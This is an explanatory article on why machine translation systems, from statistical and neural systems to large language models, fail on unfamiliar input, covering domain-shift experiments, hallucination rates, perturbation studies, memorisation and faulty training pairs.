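# Out-of-distribution failure in machine translation

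## How translation systems learn and what makes a sentence unfamiliar

Today's machine translation systems learn from examples to translate text from one language into another, and they translate a new sentence better when it closely resembles those examples. A system's training distribution is the range of texts it learned from and how often each kind appears. A sentence is out-of-distribution when it differs from those texts in subject, wording, structure or the way it combines known parts. Even good systems make mistakes on such sentences. The mistakes range from word-for-word translations that make no sense to fluent translations that have nothing to do with the source.

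### Three types of system

Statistical machine translation (SMT) was the dominant method from the mid-2000s until about 2016. Developers started from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, and counted which phrases in one language lined up with which phrases in the other to build a table of phrase pairs with probabilities. A separate language model, built from counts of word sequences in the target language, scored how natural each assembled sentence was, and the system chose the sentence with the best combined score. SMT often produced fragmented or wrong output when the training data had too few examples of a phrase, as Balashov notes in *Translation in the Wild* (2025). It had no translation for a word missing from the data. The language model could also cause errors. If "train to Paris" was frequent in the training text, "I took the train to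 Berlin" could be translated as a trip to Paris.

Neural machine translation (NMT) replaced the phrase table and the separate language model with a single neural network. Most NMT systems have two halves. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent its words in context, and a decoder produces the translation from them, one piece at a time. Training still requires parallel text. The goal, in the formulation of *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), is to make the human translations in the corpus as probable as possible under the network. For a source sentence x and a translation y made up of the pieces y₁ to yₙ, that probability is a product, which Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives in this form:

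P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

A translation network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of the translation, given the source and the pieces already produced. During training, it receives the source and the correct translation up to some point, and an algorithm adjusts it slightly to make the correct next piece more probable. On a familiar sentence, the source and the earlier pieces usually favor the same continuation. On an unfamiliar one, the source may give the decoder little useful information, while the earlier pieces still make some smooth continuation likely. This is one way the network can produce a fluent but wrong translation.

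The pieces are called tokens, and they are usually smaller than words. The subword method of *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments, so "unputdownable" might become "un", "put", "down" and "able". An NMT system can therefore produce a translation for a word that never occurred in its training text, though the translation may be wrong.

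After training, the system still has to search for a good translation, and it cannot try every possible one. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. The simplest shortcut is to take the most probable token at each step and never go back. Suppose the source is the German "Die Bank war frisch gestrichen" ("The bench was freshly painted"), where "Bank" can mean either a bank or a bench. If "bank" has probability 0.6 and "bench" 0.4, this method chooses "bank" and cannot revise the choice. Beam search keeps several candidate translations at each step, so with two candidates it would keep both "The bank" and "The bench". If the rest of the sentence then has probability 0.7 after "bench" and only 0.3 after "bank", the translation with "bench" is more probable overall, by 0.28 to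 0.18. However, Stahlberg reports that more exhaustive search often makes the output worse, because the translation to which a network gives the highest probability is often not the best one.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text-predicting network that translates when a user instructs it to. Most LLMs have no separate encoder. They process the instruction and the source sentence as one stream of text and generate the translation as its continuation. In training, the network learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, using a very large collection of web pages, books and conversations, mostly in English. This training objective does not include translation.

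Language models can translate partly because their training text contains many translations that nobody put there on purpose. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Only 0.34 percent of the chunks of text contained a sentence together with its translation, but the data held 780 billion tokens, so there were over 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages. The team then trained smaller models with and without those pairs and compared them on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and runs of up to four words a translation shares with a human reference translation. Without the pairs, a model with one billion parameters scored an average of 7.4 points lower when translating into English from the best-represented languages.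 With eight billion parameters, the loss was two or three points.

Later experiments isolated more cleanly what in the training data teaches a model to translate. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed every document they could detect that mixed two languages, about 2 percent of the text, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of the removed text, raised the score to 20.2. Putting back only the documents that switched between languages without translating, which made up most of the removed text, raised it to just 12.4. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, kept the sentences the same and changed their arrangement. Their model scored 21.95 from English into Indonesian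 when each sentence stood next to its translation, but only 1.98 when they shuffled the English sentences so that each foreign sentence stood next to an unrelated one.

Balashov doubts that neighbouring translations fully explain how LLMs learn to translate, since they make up such a small part of the data. He proposes that LLMs also learn from separate documents in different languages that happen to say much the same thing. The 9.8 points that remained in the experiment by Shao and colleagues are consistent with this, although their filter may have missed some translations. All these training experiments used small models, and in the one by Briakou and colleagues the effect shrank as model size increased, so it is unclear how much translation pairs help the largest models. Some developers now add such pairs deliberately, and public collections supply them. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), for example,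 includes aligned documents for 406 language pairs.

Current LLM translators may also write several drafts and choose among them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 round of WMT, the field's annual competition. An LLM wrote a series of drafts of each passage, with an instruction to refine them. LLMs then compared every pair of drafts and voted for the best.

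### Four ways of being unfamiliar

"Unlike the training texts" covers at least four different things, and a system may cope with one and fail on another.

A sentence may be unfamiliar because it comes from a new domain, a kind of text with its own subject and style. For example, a system trained on parliamentary debates might be given the line "Cast on 40 stitches" from a knitting pattern. The words are common, but in parliamentary debates "cast" usually refers to votes. Some experiments create this mismatch deliberately by training a system on medical text and testing it on other subjects.

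A single rare word or phrasing can also make a sentence unfamiliar, even in an ordinary domain. "She hirpled home" is a simple sentence about someone walking, but "hirple", a Scots verb for limping, is rare in most collections of English text.

A sentence can also be unfamiliar because it combines known parts in a new way. In "The dentist our goalkeeper's landlord recommended has retired", every word and construction is common, but almost certainly no training text contains them in this arrangement. Handling such cases is called compositional generalisation. Almost any sentence of more than a few words is new in this sense, and systems translate most of them without trouble, so the interesting question is which combinations they mistranslate.

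Finally, a sentence can use ordinary words and grammar to describe an unlikely event, as in "The pupil gave the headmaster detention." The system may translate it as the more probable sentence, in which the headmaster gives the pupil detention.

### Stand-ins for training data nobody can inspect

Researchers can establish that a sentence is out-of-distribution only by comparing it with the training data. They can do this when they train the system themselves, but nobody outside the company can do it for a commercial LLM, because the company does not publish the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how open AI developers are, gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

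Researchers therefore use stand-ins, and the simplest is word frequency. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) took word frequencies from public sources and defined a sentence's frequency as the geometric mean of its words' frequencies. They had an LLM rewrite English test sentences in more common and in rarer words, and kept 526 pairs that all three annotators judged to have the same meaning. LLMs then translated both versions into 100 languages. The more common wording gave better translations overall, but the rarer versions were also about three words longer on average, which may account for some of the difference. The measure also ignores word order, so "The pupil gave the headmaster detention" and "The headmaster gave the pupil detention" have the same frequency.

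Perplexity does take order into account. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The reasoning behind its use is that a model should assign low probability to text of a kind that was scarce in its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity did follow the counts of word sequences in that data closely.

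Perplexity is still only a proxy for how familiar a text is to the model. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) describes low-perplexity passages that a model generated and that have no exact match in its training data, so a low value does not prove that the model was trained on that text. A high value does not identify its cause, which could be a typing error, a Scots verb or an unlikely event, such as a headmaster in detention.

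### What bad output looks like

Six kinds of bad output recur, shown here with invented translations from German into English.

| Kind | German source and its meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Over-literal | "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof." (It's all Greek to me.) | "I only understand train station." |
| Normalised: something more common replaces the unusual content | "Der Schüler ließ den Schulleiter nachsitzen." (The pupil gave the headmaster detention.) | "The headmaster gave the pupil detention." |
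| Detached from the source | "Schlagen Sie 40 Maschen an." (Cast on 40 stitches.) | "The committee will meet again on Thursday." |
| Repeating | "Der Zug hält nicht in Fulda." (The train does not stop in Fulda.) | "The train does not stop in the train in the train in the train." |
| Wrong language | "Das Fenster klemmt." (The window is stuck.) | "La fenêtre est coincée." |
| Garbled | "Der Küfer dichtete das Fass ab." (The cooper sealed the barrel.) | "The Küf sealed ab barrel the of." |

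The sentence about the committee is a hallucination, a translation, or part of one, with no basis in the source.

Garbled text is only one of the six kinds of failure, and LLMs rarely produce it. According to Balashov, the errors of NMT systems often include nonsensical phrases and missing passages, while LLM errors are usually fluent and can mislead. Output in the wrong language was a problem with early LLMs, largely because of how they were prompted. When Briakou and colleagues had PaLM translate from English, naming the two languages in English and giving no example translations, its output was in the right language 69 percent of the time. Writing each language's name in that language ("Français" for French) raised that to 97 percent.

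Fluent errors are harder to notice. A reader who knows no German can reject the garbled, repeating and French outputs at a glance, and the train station is odd enough to raise suspicion. The outputs about the committee and the headmaster are flawless English. They have fluency, meaning that they read naturally, but they lack adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation keeps. The committee would look out of place in a knitting pattern, but nothing about the headmaster suggests an error. Real cases can be subtler. After Shao and colleagues removed the mixed-language documents, one of their models translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German that means "He's a hero to his family and his wife". This matters for post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine translation, because an editor has to notice an error before fixing it.

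### How researchers score translations

BLEU is quick to compute and repeatable, but it only counts matches with a reference translation. The wrong sentence about the headmaster contains every word of the right one, so it still gets much of the score, while a correct translation in different words loses points.

Learned metrics such as COMET are designed to measure meaning more closely. Their developers train a neural network on translations that people have already scored, and the network predicts a score for a new translation from the source, the translation and usually a human reference. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation. WMT (2026) ranks scoring software by how well its predictions correlate with human scores. Learned metrics have their own training distribution, though, so a sentence that is unfamiliar to the translation system may be unfamiliar to the metric too.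 The scoring may also be circular. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that automatic scores may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own candidate translations.

The most trusted scores come from people who mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each faulty stretch of text and record the error's severity and category. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories. Annotators mark errors as minor or major, then score the translation from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the 2025 competition, professionals used MQM for two of the language pairs evaluated by hand and ESA for the rest.

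Human scores are noisy as well. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Japanese translations of English texts. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they scored translations one at a time, and by 17 points when they scored three side by side. In the side-by-side scoring, output from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2 and a professional human translation averaged 81.3. An average that high can still include a few badly wrong sentences.

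## Systems trained on medical text and tested on other subjects

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested how neural and statistical systems handled unfamiliar domains, when neural systems were just replacing statistical ones. They used German texts and their English translations from five domains: European Union law, documents of the European Medicines Agency, software (IT), the Koran and film subtitles. They trained one neural and one statistical system on each domain and tested all ten systems on all five. These domains are much further apart than, say, news and parliamentary debates, so the test was severe.

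The two methods did about equally well in the domain they were trained on, but both did badly outside it, where NMT scored lower than SMT in 17 of the 20 combinations. Each cell gives the NMT system's BLEU score, followed by the SMT system's.

| Tested on | Trained on law | Trained on medical | Trained on IT | Trained on Koran | Trained on subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 |
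| Medical | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 |
| IT | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 |
| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 |

The medical NMT system scored 39.4 on medical text but only 3.9 on law, where the medical SMT system scored 10.2. Neither score on law describes a usable translation, but the two methods failed in different ways. Here is what the systems produced for "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), a line from the subtitles:

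| Trained on | NMT output | SMT output |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| IT | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Three of the SMT systems left German words in the output, so a reader can see that something went wrong. Some of the NMT output is obviously broken too, but "Take heed of your own souls" is good English unrelated to the source. Koehn and Knowles considered such fluent errors a particular danger for people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text they cannot read. Two more systems, one SMT and one NMT, were trained on all five domains together, and both translated the line correctly.

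### Counting the hallucinations

By 2019, NMT developers had largely moved to the Transformer, the network design that LLMs also use. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) tested whether the problem persisted with the new design. They trained an NMT and an SMT system on 1.1 million German-English sentence pairs from the medical domain and tested them on 2,000 sentences from each of the five domains. The NMT system scored 61.5 BLEU on medical text and an average of 11.7 on the other four domains. The SMT system scored 58.4 and 11.8. NMT was therefore no longer behind SMT outside its training domain, but it was still very poor there, with scores ranging from 25.3 on law to 1.1 on the Koran.

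To check whether the other test sets were simply harder, the team trained another NMT system on all five domains. It averaged 35.4 on the same four test sets. On law it scored 62.3, slightly more than on medical text, so the legal sentences were not inherently harder. But it scored only 15.9 on the Koran and 18.5 on the subtitles, even though it had trained on both, so part of the gap between these texts and the medical ones is not due to unfamiliarity.

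Unknown words are another possible explanation. Only 2.4 percent of the words in the medical test set were missing from the medical training data, compared with 9 to 20 percent in the other sets. However, the medical NMT system scored 17.1 on the IT set, which had the highest share of unknown words (20.1 percent), and only 1.1 on the Koran set, which had a slightly lower share (18.6 percent). Unknown words probably lower the scores somewhat, but they cannot account for that difference.

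BLEU does not distinguish a clumsy translation from an invented one, so the main author also rated a random sample of 100 sentences per domain, blind and with human translations mixed in. The author judged fluency without seeing the source and adequacy with the source in view. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. Outside the medical domain, 35 percent of the NMT translations met this definition, compared with 4 percent of the SMT translations. On medical text, the figures were 2 and 1 percent. In one case, the NMT system translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to section 5.2.

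SMT also did poorly on this task. The author found 57 percent of its translations outside the medical domain inadequate, against 84 percent for NMT. But the inadequate SMT translations were usually not fluent either. On the Koran, only 2 percent of the SMT output was fluent, compared with 36 percent for NMT.

These figures are weak evidence because the only rater was also an author. Blinding may not have helped much, since untranslated German words can reveal which output came from SMT. But the NMT result held up in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Wang and Sennrich trained two new NMT systems on medical text from the same source and had two native German speakers rate the output. The systems' hallucination rates outside the medical domain were 35 and 33 percent. The raters agreed on adequacy 82 percent of the time.

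### Why the output can be fluent and unrelated

An SMT system has to account for every part of the source sentence. If its phrase table has no entry for a word, it can copy the word into the output, as with "Schaue". An NMT system doesn't have to cover the whole source. Müller and colleagues propose that when the encoder's representation of a sentence is unlike anything from training, it can have almost no effect on the output. The decoder would then produce text that was common in its English training data, which for a medical system might be a sentence about kidneys.

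In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) later looked for evidence of this hypothesis inside a network. They trained an English-German system on standard data from the WMT competition, tested it on TED talks, and classed as hallucinated the 652 of 7,883 sentences whose translations had almost nothing in common with the reference. They measured how often they could predict the correct German word from the numbers inside the encoder. At the first stage, before the network takes context into account, they succeeded 39.0 percent of the time on the whole test set but only 28.6 percent on the hallucinated sentences. Later stages of the encoder did not close the gap. This fits the idea that the decoder receives poor information about the source. However, selecting sentences by low overlap with the reference also selects those with difficult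 vocabulary, where prediction would be harder anyway.

Wang and Sennrich investigated a second cause, called exposure bias. Standard training always supplies the correct beginning of a translation, so a network is never trained to continue its own output, which may contain mistakes. Wang and Sennrich suspected that networks therefore rely too much on the words they have already produced.

One experiment measured the probability that a medical system gave to each token of the correct translation of non-medical sentences, and compared it with the probability the system gave to random medical sentences of equal length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the unrelated medical sentence was about as probable. So if the first words are wrong, the system can go on to complete a medical sentence with little loss of probability. On medical input,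 the correct opening had a much larger advantage, which explains why hallucinations rarely started there.

The same pattern may help explain Stahlberg's finding that searching more thoroughly for a probable translation can make the output worse. A wide beam search keeps more candidates with an unlikely opening, and a hallucination among them can become the most probable candidate as later words are added. In one of Wang and Sennrich's systems, the share of out-of-domain translations that were hallucinations rose from 27 percent when the search kept one candidate to 33 percent with four and 39 percent with fifty.

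Minimum risk training avoids exposure bias because the network learns from translations that it generates itself. For each source sentence x, it produces several candidate translations ỹ, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the expected loss, or risk:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over the candidates, and Δ measures how far a candidate is from the reference translation y. Wang and Sennrich used four candidates and set Δ to 1 minus a BLEU score between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two candidates. The network gives probability 0.7 to a hallucination with a loss of 0.9, and 0.3 to a decent translation with a loss of 0.2. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training lowers the risk by shifting probability to the decent translation.

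After this additional training, hallucinations outside the medical domain fell from 35 to 29 percent in one system and from 33 to 26 percent in the other. Scores on medical text barely changed, so a developer who tested only on familiar text would have missed the improvement. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it" with standard training and "We have found it" with minimum risk training. Sometimes minimum risk training only made the failure easier to see. With standard training, a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning in a medicine leaflet. With minimum risk training, it became "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong, but readers would be unlikely to trust it. Exposure bias is at most part of the explanation, since about four in five hallucinations remained.

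### Other remedies

Training a system further on a small amount of text from the new domain works well, but developers often do not know the domain in advance, or no such text exists. Romansh, for example, has about 40,000 native speakers in Switzerland, and its parallel text covers few domains. Müller and colleagues trained a German-Romansh system on legal text and press releases. It scored 52.5 on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts.

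They therefore tried several methods that need no text from the new domain. The figures are for German-English translation outside the medical domain.

| Method | What changes | Hallucinations | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NMT | – | 35% | 11.7 |
| Subword regularization | Training splits the same words into tokens in varying ways | 37% | 11.2 |
| Distillation | A second network learns from the translations of the first | 33% | 13.1 |
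| Reconstruction | The network must also be able to recover the source from its own translation | 29% | 12.5 |

Reconstruction reduced hallucinations most, which makes sense because the source sentence "But be subtle about it" can't be recovered from a translation about kidneys. It also fixed some partial hallucinations. For a legal text about Turkish output as a share of "Chinese production", the standard system produced "Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a type of cell that drug makers use. The system with reconstruction produced "Chinese production", although it still garbled the word for Turkey. Its output was also somewhat less fluent overall. Distillation gave the highest BLEU score in the table but hardly changed the hallucination rate, and with samples this small, a difference of two points could be chance.

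The team also had systems produce 50 candidate translations and choose among them, partly by how well each one predicted the source. Combining this with reconstruction raised the average to 13.0 BLEU for German-English and 21.6 for German-Romansh. None of these methods came close to the 35.4 BLEU of a system trained on all the domains.

### The same tests with large language models

Koehn and Knowles (2017) described domain mismatch as one of six challenges. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) revisited these challenges using Llama 2, Meta's family of open LLMs. They further trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions on German-English translation and compared them with small NMT systems.

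| Challenge | Finding in 2017 | With Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar domains | NMT worse than SMT in 17 of 20 combinations | Persists, at a higher level of quality |
| Little parallel text | With under 400,000 words, NMT scored 1.6 BLEU and SMT 16.4 | Eased: the smaller model did best with 100,000 sentence pairs, the larger with 10,000 |
| Rare words | NMT translated 60% of unseen words correctly and SMT 53%, but both were weak on rare verbs and adjectives | Persists |
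| Long sentences | NMT worse than SMT from about 60 tokens | Eased: quality held up even in documents of more than 500 words |
| Word alignment | The network's internal weights did not reliably show which source word an output word came from | Persists |
| Beam search | Very wide searches made translations worse | Less relevant; the new problem is speed, at 30 seconds per translation against 0.3 |

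Pang and colleagues trained each model on one of the same five domains. The smaller model scored 62.0 on law after training on law, but about 40 points less after training on the Koran. Its mistakes were mostly less drastic than those of 2017. After medical training, for example, it translated "Tatort" ("crime scene") as "scene of the accident" in an otherwise reasonable sentence. The larger model did better both inside and outside its training domain, but it still did worse outside than inside.

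In *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, on the five domains without additional training. The seven included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All did worst on the Koran and best on IT. About half of the errors concerned accuracy, 30 percent style and 11 to 12 percent terminology. Output that did not work as a translation at all accounted for no more than 0.23 percent of errors. DeepSeek-V3, one of the seven models tested, marked the errors, so small differences between models mean little.

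Scores for a later model, GPT-5, look similar. In tests reported in *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it scored 43.0 BLEU on medical text, 36.9 on IT and 18.8 on the Koran. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on parallel text scored slightly higher on all three. On COMET, which depends less on exact wording, the two were almost level on medical text, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead on the Koran. This suggests that GPT-5 mostly gets the meaning right but does not always use each domain's usual terms and style.

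The test sentences come from public collections, and an LLM's training data very probably includes laws, medicine leaflets and translations of the Koran, so these results do not show that LLMs translate unfamiliar text well. In that respect, LLMs resemble the older systems trained on all five domains, which also did much better than those trained on one.

Current models can still fail on text that is scarcer online. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) describes a test on the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. For a work that already had a published translation, 30 LLM translations had an average quality score of 95.2 and 5 critical errors in total. For a work that had none, 30 translations averaged 79.9 and had 57 critical errors. Most of that difference came from two passages full of pharmacological terms, which every model translated badly.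 The models translated the rest of the second work almost as well as the first, so the lack of a published translation cannot fully explain the difference. The dense technical vocabulary is the more likely cause.

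## Small changes to the input that produce unrelated output

A film subtitle differs greatly from a medical translation system's training text. Much smaller differences, such as an extra word, a missing letter or one syllable typed twenty times, can also produce unrelated output.

### The Google Translate prophecies

In April 2017, a few months after Google described its new neural system, Language Log's *Electric sheep* discussed the results of typing repeated meaningless syllables into Google Translate. Repeating a two-character Thai sequence 18 to 24 times produced "This is how it is supposed to be". Repeating it 25 times produced a different output, and 26 times produced another.

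The following year, Reddit users noticed that such output often sounded like prophecy (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*). When Motherboard, a technology news site, typed "dog" 19 times and translated it from Maori, Google Translate returned a message about the Doomsday Clock and "the end times and Jesus' return". Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced text that mentioned cubits and the "sons of Gershon".

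Some users suspected that the text came from private messages, which Google denied, and others blamed ghosts. Alexander Rush, a translation researcher at Harvard, told Motherboard that training teaches a neural system to produce something that looks like human language whatever the input, so very strange input produces fluent text unrelated to it. A Language Log post put more weight on instability. The network feeds its own results back into itself at each step, and in such systems a small difference at the start can grow into a large one. The post's author thought a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of the nonsense, but warned that more normal sentences might trigger it too.

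Neither account explains why the output was religious. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have much less translated text than languages like English or Chinese, and that the Bible has been translated into many languages. If scripture made up a large part of the training data for a small language, the system might produce similar text when the input made no sense. Some of the Somali output resembled particular verses in Exodus and Numbers.

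Nobody tested these explanations on Google's system. The company declined to say whether it trained on religious texts, so the share of scripture in its data is unknown. A later anecdote shows that the input doesn't have to be gibberish. In the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, an openly available neural system received a Marathi sentence, translated from English by Google, about the UN's human rights office in Colombia. The system returned fluent English about children who now serve at a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses.

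### Inserting a single token

Google researchers soon studied the problem with input much closer to normal. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, started from sentences that a system already translated acceptably and inserted one token into each. *Hallucination*, an online summary of the study, describes the procedure:

1. Translate a German-English test set and score each translation with a version of BLEU that counts only shared words and shared pairs of words. Discard every sentence that scores 0.09 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1.
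2. Insert a token at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle. The tokens are the 100 most common ones, the 100 rarest, 100 from in between, and punctuation marks.
3. Translate the altered sentence and compare the result with the translation of the original sentence. A score of 0.01 or less counts as a hallucination.

When the system took the most probable token at each step, the researchers could make it hallucinate on 73 percent of the sentences. With beam search, the figure was 48 percent. The researchers tried hundreds of insertions on each sentence and counted the sentence if even one caused a hallucination, so the chance that any one stray word will cause a hallucination is much lower than these rates. The system used a network design that the Transformer has since replaced. A very small Transformer hallucinated on 15 percent of sentences on average.

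The criterion is also broader than the usual meaning of hallucination. It compares two translations with each other, without reference to the source, so it covers repetitive text and output left mostly in German as well as fluent but invented text.

Adding altered copies of the training sentences to the training data reduced the problem more than any other remedy the team tried. But it mostly protected against the kinds of tokens and positions included in those copies.

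Small changes to the input cause hallucinations much less often in larger systems. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) misspelled words, changed capital letters and inserted common tokens in English sentences, then had several systems translate them into 31 languages. ChatGPT and the three models of the M2M-100 family, which covers 100 languages, never hallucinated when translating into the five languages with the most training data. For the seven languages with the least, the largest M2M model hallucinated on 0.3 percent of the altered sentences. The test used only the 20 percent of sentences that the systems translated best, so the rates for ordinary text could be higher.

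### Deleting a letter or a word

Deleting a word or character mostly removes information, rather than adding misleading information as an insertion does. In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) trained Transformers on one million or ten million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, in both directions between English and Chinese. The models' input and output were split into single characters instead of subword tokens. From 2,000 test sentences, the researchers kept those whose translations had a BLEU score above 0.5 (out of 1), then deleted each character one at a time, and then each word. They examined by hand every case in which the score fell below 0.1 and sorted the errors into four categories.

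| Category | Altered English source | Meaning of the Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Word changing: only the damaged word is wrong | "Occupational heath and occupational risks" | Occupational ethics and occupational dangers |
| Inability: the model copies English instead of translating | "Christian PeaceAction Groups" | "Christian Peaction Groups", in English letters |
| Missing parts: what remains is correct | "esidential institutions: services for children" | Services for children |
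| Irrelevant: no relation to the source | "aternal breastfeeding" | Raising funds for UN peacekeeping operations |

A changed word did not automatically count as a severe error. The other three categories together accounted for 93 cases among about 92,500 altered sentences, or 0.1 percent, and only 26 of those were irrelevant output. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.007 to 0.32 percent. Even if every severe error had come from a different sentence, no model would have failed on more than 7 percent of its original sentences. That is far below the 73 percent for insertion, but the network design, the text and the number of attempts per sentence also differed, so the gap does not show that deletion is less disruptive.

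More than half of the severe errors were cases of inability. These occurred because the Chinese side of the training data contained names left in English, so the models had learned that copying English is sometimes correct. When the researchers removed sentences with English letters on the Chinese side and retrained one model, this kind of error disappeared. The mention of peacekeeping funds has no such simple explanation, although the phrase probably appears often in United Nations documents.

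### Memorised training examples

Adding one word to a sentence can make a network produce an unrelated translation, but this happens with only some sentences. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) proposes that the network has memorised the sentences that are fragile in this way. The idea comes from Feldman's long-tail theory, which holds that a network has to memorise unusual training examples to do well on rare kinds of input, because no other examples teach it what to do.

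The memorisation value of a training example measures how much a model's performance on that example depends on having trained on it:

mem(i) = E[M(i) | i in the training set] − E[M(i) | i left out]

M(i) is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the model's translation of example i matches the reference, and E is the average over many trained models. Suppose ten models train on random selections of the data, and six of those selections include a certain sentence pair. The six models trained on it score 0.95, 0.90, 1.00, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80 on that pair, an average of 0.90. The other four score 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, an average of 0.25. The memorisation value is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. For an ordinary sentence, the averages might be 0.80 and 0.75, which gives 0.05, because a model can learn to translate it well from other examples.

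Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers in this way, each on about 101,000 of 160,000 German-English pairs from TED talks. The pair "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had one of the highest values, 0.94. A plain sentence about people having the same brain had a value of 0.

The researchers then took the 100 most memorised examples and 100 random others, and inserted 30 common tokens, one at a time, at the start of every sentence. With overlap in runs of characters as the score, 51 of the memorised sentences led to at least one hallucination, and 431 in total across all insertions. Only one random sentence led to a hallucination, and it did so once. With BLEU as the score, 42 memorised sentences and two random ones led to hallucinations.

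The result depends on how memorisation is measured, though. When M counted only exact matches to the whole reference, the numbers were 8 and 4, and with 100 sentences in each group a difference that small could be chance. It is also unclear whether memorisation causes the fragility. The memorised examples in the paper include sums, shouted commands and nonsense syllables, some with translations too free for any model to predict. Such sentences might be fragile because they are unusual. Raunak and colleagues left open how memorised sentences relate to out-of-domain ones.

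### Faulty pairs in the training data

Hallucinations also occur on unaltered sentences. Raunak and colleagues suspected that these come from faulty training pairs, in which the "translation" belongs to another sentence. Such pairs are common in data scraped from the web. To test their suspicion, they added 21,000 faulty pairs to the TED data in four arrangements, trained a model on each version and had every model translate the same 21 German sentences. The sample outputs below are all for a sentence that means "This is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future."

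| Faulty pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | A correct translation |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target | 7 hallucinations | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| 21,000 different sources that share 21 targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
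| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 repeating outputs | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and so on |
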